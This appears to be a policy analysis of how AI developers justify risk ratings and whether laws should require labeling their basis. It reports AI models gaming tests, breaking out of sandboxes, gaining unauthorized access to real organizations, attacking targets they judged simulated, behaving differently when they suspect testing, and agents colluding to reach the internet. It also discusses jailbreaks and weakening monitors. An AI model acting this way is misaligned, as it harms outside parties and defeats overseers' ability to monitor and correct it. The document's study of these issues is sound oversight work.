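OpenAI's argument against a Critical rating is a claim about the model's capability, and OpenAI supports it with four harder tests. Three are new and use unpublished experimental data, so a model can't have memorized the answers. The scores below are the standard model's, or those of a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals where OpenAI reported them and they were better.

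| What the model must predict | Threshold | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below every threshold. Refusals do not explain the low scores, since the helpful-only version did no better than the standard one on the protein test. The thresholds are the weak point, because OpenAI calls them preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The tasks are also proxies, so a model that predicts mutations in a bacterial virus poorly might still help an expert in some other way.

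An older test shows how such evidence can mislead. OpenAI used to ask models to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without telling them that only one does. Astra scored 0%, worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%, although Astra is more capable in most respects. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out the number of correct answers from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has now retired the test.

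Outside testers saw some gains that the four scores don't reflect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how well models could disguise dangerous genetic sequences so that DNA suppliers would not recognize them. The helpful-only versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same average scores, 0.728 and 0.726, but Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the plan in that answer would work in practice.

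OpenAI relies on safeguards against known threats, and their measured strength depends on who tests them. On OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests. SecureBio compiled a separate list of requests that it thought a model should refuse, and Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because the lists differ, but they show that the 99.8% figure depends on OpenAI's view of what is dangerous.

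OpenAI argues that an occasional harmful answer doesn't defeat its safeguards, because a novice would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and "refusals, blocks, and bans" create enough friction to prevent this. If someone needs answers to ten requests from SecureBio's list, and each attempt has an independent 17.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, they would need about 58 attempts on average. The argument then depends on whether OpenAI bans the account before it makes that many. OpenAI describes how it escalates suspicious accounts for review but doesn't publish how many flagged requests lead to a ban.

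The calculation is rough because the answers a model doesn't refuse vary widely in risk, as SecureBio has noted. It also assumes that the person has only one account.

### Safeguards carried over from an earlier model

OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. The company treats both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It wrote that it had applied the same safeguards it described for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

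The underlying claim is still about mitigations, but the argument for them relies on the earlier models. That argument is reasonable within limits, because the new models refuse far more reliably. On the fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 73%, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse.) But a reader who wants to know how well the filters work has to find the GPT-5.6 card and assume that filters designed for one model perform as well on the next. That assumption would be false for classifiers of a model's internal activity, which OpenAI notes need separate training for each model.

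### Fable and Mythos, one model in two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes two products that "are the same underlying model" but have different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says "allows us to make it available to all users". Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

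The statement about availability is the clearest public mitigation claim by any leading developer. It means that Anthropic would not offer this model to everyone without the safeguards. It also explains why Anthropic has to vet the users of Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards.

Anything Anthropic claims the underlying model cannot do must hold for both products. It makes one such claim about biology. Its policy distinguishes help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided version 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

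The CB-2 decision drew on an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos made the teams about seven times faster. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.

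These figures show that the model helps experts a great deal. Anthropic still places it below CB-2 because no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and because the model tended to overestimate the novelty of its ideas and cite only loosely relevant research. Anthropic therefore claims that the model speeds up experts but does not yet give them workable plans for something new.

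Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. He describes such judgments as "a function of vibes". OpenAI's four thresholds for novel threats are preliminary, but readers can see how far Astra fell short of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in the summer, so "not CB-2" may mean something slightly different for the spring models than for version 5.2.

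For known weapons and for cyberattacks, the two products need separate arguments:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Everyone | Approved organizations |
| Main protection against misuse | Strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Vetting, with more permissive safeguards |
| What would undermine the argument | A jailbreak that works on the safeguards | A dishonest applicant or a hijacked account |
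| What a thief with the weights would have | The underlying model | The same model |

The last row explains why security matters as much for Fable as for Mythos.

### What Fable's safeguards cost and how they changed

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, another Claude model can answer instead. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, users complained that it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside testing showed the weights had not changed, and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

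In scores Anthropic published in September, Fable 5.1 was 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a command-line test. Paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cyber content. The company had given those safeguards a wider safety margin, which makes false alarms more likely. Fable's scores therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

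In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, according to paddo. The fallback model is weaker and can do less damage when it fails, but a test of the product's safety has to cover both models.

Fable also shows that a mitigation claim can change quickly while the model stays the same. Shortly after the June launch, a jailbreak led the United States to impose export controls on the models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure applies only to that known technique, not to ones attackers have yet to invent.

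In August, by contrast, Anthropic had Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, while still blocking sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

The percentage alone doesn't show whether this made Fable more dangerous. Suppose the filter had been blocking 1,000 requests a day, 10 of them dangerous. If the 850 requests it now lets through are all harmless, the protection is as good as before. If Anthropic had loosened the filter at random, 8 or 9 of the 10 dangerous requests would now get an answer. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, which suggests that it chose carefully which requests to let through, but only a new test with dangerous requests could confirm that.

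Restricted versions of this kind are now common. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a note for the research firm Futurum, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each limit access to the configurations most capable at cyberattacks.

The table classifies the main conclusions by what they depend on.

| Model and risk | Conclusion | Basis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Critical, with sufficient safeguards for launch | Mitigations | Known jailbreaks produced no qualifying attack; four companies found no serious new one |
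| GPT-6 Astra, known biological and chemical weapons | High, with High safeguards | Mitigations | Three of four thresholds passed; 82.9% of SecureBio's dangerous requests refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, novel biological and chemical weapons | Not Critical | Capability | All four thresholds missed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, both areas | High, with the safeguards of GPT-5.6 | Mitigations, by comparison with earlier models | More reliable refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
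| Claude Fable 5.2, biology and cyberattacks | Suitable for all users | Mitigations | Strong safeguards added to the shared model |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, biology and cyberattacks | Suitable for approved organizations | Mitigations | Verification programs |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, novel biological and chemical weapons | CB-2 not reached | Capability | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

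Most of these conclusions depend partly on the model's refusals, and none depends on model behavior alone. Both companies back up the refusals with filters and account checks.

### The UK's test with safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the range, a simulated company network, without human help in every run that finished. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it. The first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

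The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result is good evidence for that rating, and it comes from a government body with no stake in the product. It also reduces the doubt left by Irregular's results, because the network was a hardened target.

The attack was easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, and the institute had switched off the safeguards. The absence of defenders may matter a lot. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 52% of attempts at evading detection.

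The institute's test did not involve the refusals, monitors and account checks that an ordinary ChatGPT customer would have to get past, so its result is little evidence of what such a customer could do. It also does not show that those safeguards work. The evidence on the safeguards comes from OpenAI's own figures and the findings of companies it hired.

The test is directly relevant to people who don't face the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals through further training would be in a position close to the institute's, as would an employee with access to an unprotected version. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, so a group with the €1 million budget in the Code's security rules could afford several thousand attempts. Since expense would not stop an attacker who had a copy of the model, protection would depend mostly on the security around the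 weights.

### Which reports are legal disclosures

The system cards for Astra and for the Fable and Mythos models came out before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, so of the two state laws, only SB 53 covers them.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53. OpenAI rates Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and the safety overview that opens Astra's card mentions neither SB 53 nor the Code. A Californian who wants to hold OpenAI to the card's contents would first have to establish which parts OpenAI published to comply with SB 53.

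These documents are even harder to connect to the EU rules. Both companies signed the Code, so they owe the AI Office a Model Report. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report that its leadership used to approve the launch. It does not present the section as a summary of the EU Model Report. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI considers the card to be the public summary that the Code sometimes requires, or decided that none was needed.

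The Astra card discloses more than California requires, because OpenAI published results on software attacks both with and without safeguards. OpenAI withheld the details of its biological threat scenarios because those details could help an attacker, and shared them only with selected outside experts.

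## What published reports rest on: loss of control

Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and account checks, offer much less protection against a model that acts on its own initiative against its developer or users. A developer can argue that this risk is acceptable on four grounds: the model lacks the ability to act this way, it lacks the tendency, monitoring would catch such actions in time, or earlier models caused no such harm.

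Claims about a model's ability are capability claims, claims about its tendencies are behavior claims, and claims about monitoring are mitigation claims. The record of earlier models is indirect evidence, usually about behavior, and is useful only if the new model resembles them.

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The argument for that rating uses all four grounds, but for the most serious cases it depends mainly on the model's tendencies, which are the hardest thing to test.

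### The argument behind "low"

Mowshowitz notes that the Mythos 5.2 system card presents its rating as an update to an earlier assessment. The reasoning comes from Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also refers to the August report for its "low" rating.

Anthropic's rating covers only the most catastrophic outcomes, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, an online forum post about the August report. A model could therefore break rules fairly often and still receive a "low" rating.

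Anthropic's argument has eight claims. One is that the company has considered the right threats, and another is that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. "Misalignment" here means a tendency to act against what the developer intends. The other six claims correspond to the four grounds as follows.

| Claim | Ground |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Ability |
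| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Tendency |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely | Tendency, supported partly by experience with earlier models |
| The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Mainly tendency |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and other safeguards |
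| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and other safeguards |

Anthropic is much less confident in its safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment than in those against milder kinds. For that worst case, the rating has to depend mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely and on the model being unable to act on it unnoticed.

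Anthropic judges hidden pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which supports only a weaker conclusion on its own. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each support "unlikely". A review of the actual training supports "somewhat unlikely", as do experiments with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial.

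How far these add up depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. A reader who started with even odds and treated the four arguments as independent would multiply the odds:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a chance of just under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four arguments drew on the same evidence, the chance would stay near 20%. The actual chance must be between these figures, because the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend partly on how models behave in tests, and a model that recognizes tests would weaken both arguments.

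### Ability is becoming a weaker ground

The claim about covert abilities was already somewhat weaker by September. Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.1 that the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as "weak evidence" that the model might be harder to monitor. In its August report, Anthropic lists the possibility that covert abilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation of its argument.

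A related capability claim is that the models cannot yet replace Anthropic's researchers. This matters for loss of control because a model that does more of the research has more opportunities to interfere with it. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In early November the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this risk. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but rejects that decision.

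### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models higher over time, although some of its test results have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models deployed by summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) kept "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but put the risk higher than for previous models. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous at that level of capability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

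| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a better rating in June than it gave Mythos 5.2 in November, though Mythos 5.2 behaves much better in the sandbox test described below. This is because the rating also reflects how much Anthropic trusts its evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the rating change in August. In September Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents came to light.

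### The record of earlier models

The incidents directly weakened the argument from experience. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

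The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, which Anthropic discovered in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the case to January 2026 and says it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 "very low" in April and June, it did not know that one of its earlier models had broken into somebody's computers.

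In all four cases, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It provides much better evidence than the first search, but only about harm that a model does over the internet. Quiet interference with research inside the company might leave no sign of internet access.

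The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, so they count as known misalignment, for which Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low. That claim is consistent with the incidents only because the rating concerns catastrophes. It would be false as a general statement that earlier models had not acted against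 anyone's interests.

### The weakened sandbox

The most encouraging figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a test in a sandbox. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security gives these results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
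| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The sandbox was weak, so a low score is unlikely to mean that the model couldn't escape. The test mainly measures a model's tendency to escape, and Mythos 5.2's rate is less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's. On its face, this is strong evidence that Anthropic corrected a serious fault between June and November.

The 3.1% does not translate into a level of catastrophic risk. Reading a file outside the sandbox is usually a minor breach, and most real systems are harder to escape. But one scenario in 32 is not rare for a model that does a lot of work. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

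It is also unclear whether newer models score better because they are better trained or because they are better at recognizing tests. Only better training would make them safer in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

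### When 96% of test runs include suspicion

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's testing. This weakens any behavior claim based on such tests, because the evaluators have very few examples of what the model does when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, which may be the case in much of its real work.

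If suspicion makes the model behave perfectly in some of the sandbox scenarios, the rate in the remaining scenarios must be higher than 3.1% to produce the same overall score.

| Share of scenarios in which suspicion makes the model behave perfectly | Rate of violations in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

In the 92% row, Mythos 5.2 behaves as badly when it suspects nothing as Mythos 5 did overall. The score would still have fallen from 39% to 3.1%, without any improvement in the model's underlying tendencies.

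These are the upper and lower bounds consistent with the numbers, and the true effect is probably much smaller than the bottom row shows. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model that considers a possibility may then dismiss it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can make its behavior worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, gave invalid reasons for thinking so, and attacked them. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If Mythos 5.2 behaved the same way, its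 test score could overstate how often it breaks out in real work.

One Anthropic measure comes closer to capturing the effect of test awareness on behavior. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. According to the system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

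The 43% figure doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of either, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit results. The criticism is fair, because which row of the table is closest to the truth depends on the size of the effect. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem. Its August report lists more widespread test awareness as a limitation, and Help Net Security reports that the company thinks Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

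Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Mythos 5's 39% is therefore good evidence of a fault, while Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is weaker evidence that the fault is gone.

Observing models during real work could partly make up for this weakness. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. The monitoring found no overtly malicious acts, deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception. This is better evidence of the model's tendencies than many more staged scenarios would be, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test. But a rate of 0.01% would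 still mean 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. The monitoring could also have missed worse behavior, so a model that is harder to monitor weakens both the evidence about its tendencies and the assurance that monitoring would catch misbehavior.

The Code requires Anthropic to explain why its tests are a fair guide to real use, but this explanation goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public.

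### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rates how likely misalignment is to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks start with capability thresholds, so their arguments rest first on what a model is able to do. The rest of the argument matters once a model crosses a threshold.

During 2026, OpenAI has moved away from arguing that its models lack the ability to cause a loss of control. In February it argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had limited autonomy, but after the Hugging Face break-in it required broader monitoring.

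AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four ways OpenAI now checks model behavior: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. This affects the fixed tests most directly. It affects monitoring of internal use less, because that monitoring covers real tasks.

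Monitoring is also losing some of its value. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is markedly harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind has conceded that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the previous version, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech's report on AISI's findings. In AISI's tests, Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

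AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. A developer can still rely on monitoring but would need to retest it with each new model. Because monitorability has changed, a result from GPT-5.6 or an earlier Gemini is weaker evidence about their current versions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve some credit for these disclosures, which weaken their own safety arguments. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires a developer to report that its model has become harder to monitor.

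### What goes to the states in confidence

Much of the risk arises before a model has any customers. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. Most begin inside the developer's company, for example with a model sabotaging safety research, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself to outside computers. Only two concern sabotage at rival AI developers and governments.

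California and New York require a public transparency report only when a model is deployed, so a model that is never released may never have one. Model 2, for example, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 in July, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

Large frontier developers send the specific findings to the states privately, in summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. They must normally send these summaries every three months, to California now and also to New York from January 1, 2027. In both the summaries and the public reports, developers don't have to state whether a conclusion of low risk depends on the models' weak abilities, their good conduct in tests they recognized as tests, or monitoring.

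There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, because an honest account of where monitoring falls short would help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse an unreleased model. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from comparing what a company tells the state with what it tells the public. Even if California published its copy, researchers could make only a partial comparison for Model 2, because Anthropic redacted the public version of its August Risk Report. Anthropic published that report under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer without such a policy could give the state its assessment of an internal model and publish none of it.

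## Should the law require the basis to be labeled?

A labeling duty would require a developer to state whether each risk conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities, its good behavior, or safeguards. The EU's AI Office can already work this out from a signatory's Model Report. The duty would therefore add most to the documents the public reads and to developers' filings in California and New York.

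The case for the duty has five premises:

1. Claims about capability, behavior and mitigations fail under different events.
2. A bare conclusion of "low risk" hides which of them the developer relies on.
3. Regulators and the public would act differently if they knew.
4. Developers can apply the labels consistently.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost.

Critics have more to say against the last two than against the first three.

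### How researchers classify safety arguments

Researchers who write about safety cases already sort arguments in much the same way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four building blocks and orders them by how powerful an AI system each one suits, starting with the weakest systems.

| Type of argument | What the developer argues | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Capability |
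| Control | The system can't cause one given the control measures | Mitigation |
| Trustworthiness | The system behaves well although it could cause substantial harm | Behavior |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the system is safe | None |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used the same four types and predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, because the methods for showing it were relatively well established. Models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds, and developers would then need arguments not yet tested in the real world. OpenAI reached that point for cyberattacks in less than two years.

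A label would be more informative now than in 2024, when most developers could have written "inability" beside most conclusions. The basis now differs between models, and between risks for the same model.

### Do the claims fail separately?

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies these types to AI systems that manipulate people, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Inability and control arguments both require the system's abilities to stay below some threshold. A control argument assumes that the testers who attacked the safeguards did at least as well as the system could, which is hard to defend once the system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. A single jump in ability could therefore invalidate both a capability claim and a mitigation claim.

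Still, the two claims can break at different points. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 10% chance that its model talks its way to a secret password. If one employee can release the password, the model must persuade that person less than 10% of the time. If two employees must both agree, and the model's chances with each are independent, the rule works until the model can persuade one person about 32% of the time:

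0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10

If a model persuades one person in five, the claim that it is too unpersuasive to be dangerous no longer holds. It would still get past both employees only 4% of the time if their decisions were independent. The real figure may well be higher, because an argument that works on one employee may also work on the other. The two-person rule could also fail for a reason unrelated to the model, for example if the company dropped it to save time. A reader who knows which claim the developer relies on knows whether to watch for a more persuasive model or a change to the two-person rule.

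### What readers can already infer

A skeptic could object to the second premise on the grounds that published conclusions often give some indication of their basis. For example, a careful reader of Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra can tell that the model's release depends on safeguards.

But those companies chose to be that clear. In July 2025 the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards and what they included. SB 53 has since required transparency reports, but it sets no standard for their content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its September 2025 analysis that model cards vary so widely in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. A developer that lists 15 weaknesses over 200 pages may look worse than one that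 lists none in 10 pages. If both had to state what their conclusions depend on, readers could at least compare them on that point.

More of the same kind of disclosure would not necessarily help. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 on ten principles with a four-level rubric. Two principles scored 0 ("absent"), five scored 1 ("vague") and three, including transparency, scored 2 ("partial"), one level below the top. On transparency, the analysis found that the law produces plenty of disclosure but includes no check on whether readers understand it.

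These scores are limited evidence for a labeling duty because they rate the statute rather than any company's system card, and some of the principles, such as the handling of rights in training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The finding on transparency does support the second premise, because a reader can have hundreds of pages and still not know which test result or safeguard the conclusion depends on.

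### Who would use the label?

Illinois, the third state to adopt a law of this kind, also relies on readers to judge what developers publish. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law because the act requires disclosure and leaves the public to decide which models are good or bad ("buyer beware"), rather than giving the state that power.

An ordinary buyer, such as somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday, would probably ignore a label. A company building its own product on the model would have more use for it, because the developer's filter may not cover that product.

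Regulators would gain the most from labels. Suppose an office has 30 risk conclusions on file, of which 18 depend on safeguards, 7 on models' limited ability and 5 on their good behavior. Officials could start with the 18 when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, with the 7 when a new technique makes existing models much better at hacking, and with the 5 when researchers show that models recognize a popular behavior test. Without labels, these small offices would have to reread all 30 each time.

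The checks also require different skills and records. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify those companies' claims. To verify a capability claim, an agency needs testers who can draw out a model's abilities. For a mitigation claim, it needs people who can attack filters and inspect security, and for a behavior claim, it needs records of what the model did in ordinary work.

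A useful label would also have to name the setting it applies to. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test in which OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity, so that it could measure the agents' abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. A conclusion that depends on the public product's safeguards doesn't show that a test like this is safe.

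### Arguments that need all three claims

The fourth premise is harder to defend, because the most serious conclusions tend to rest on every kind of claim. Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk, for example, rests on all three, along with the record of earlier models. If developers can list every kind of claim on the label, most will, and the label will be worthless.

A better rule would require the developer to remove a claim and check whether the risk would still be acceptable. In the thousand-request example, the result depends on how many useful answers the developer will accept. The column headings show how many get through in each case.

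| Limit on useful answers | Filter removed (80) | Refusals removed (40) | Both removed (800) | Accurate label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Too many | Too many | Too many | Depends on the refusals and the filter together |
| 50 | Too many | Acceptable | Too many | Depends on the filter |
| 100 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Too many | Depends on at least one of the two |
| 900 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on limited ability |

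With a limit of 100, removing the safeguards one at a time would suggest that neither matters, so the developer must also test with both removed. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since five safeguards have 32 combinations. Seven tests would cover the full product, the product without each safeguard in turn, and the model with no safeguards. They would miss some cases in which two safeguards back each other up, but would give readers most of what they need to know.

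Developers can't switch off a model's good tendencies in the same way, but they can assume that the model is trying to cause harm and ask whether the other claims would be enough. Anthropic's "low" rating would probably fail this check, because the company has limited confidence in its safeguards against severe misalignment that it hasn't noticed. An accurate label would therefore be "depends on behavior", which would be more informative than a list of all four grounds.

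### Unclear boundaries and aging categories

Even with such a rule, two developers could classify the same safeguard differently. Refusal training, for example, is a mitigation in the Code but works by changing the model's behavior. A developer could reasonably object if New York required it to label refusal training "behavior" and the EU required it to use "mitigation". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills with the EU's AI Act and other international approaches, found broad agreement on the outlines of regulation but disagreement on key definitions and scope. It adds that such details have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

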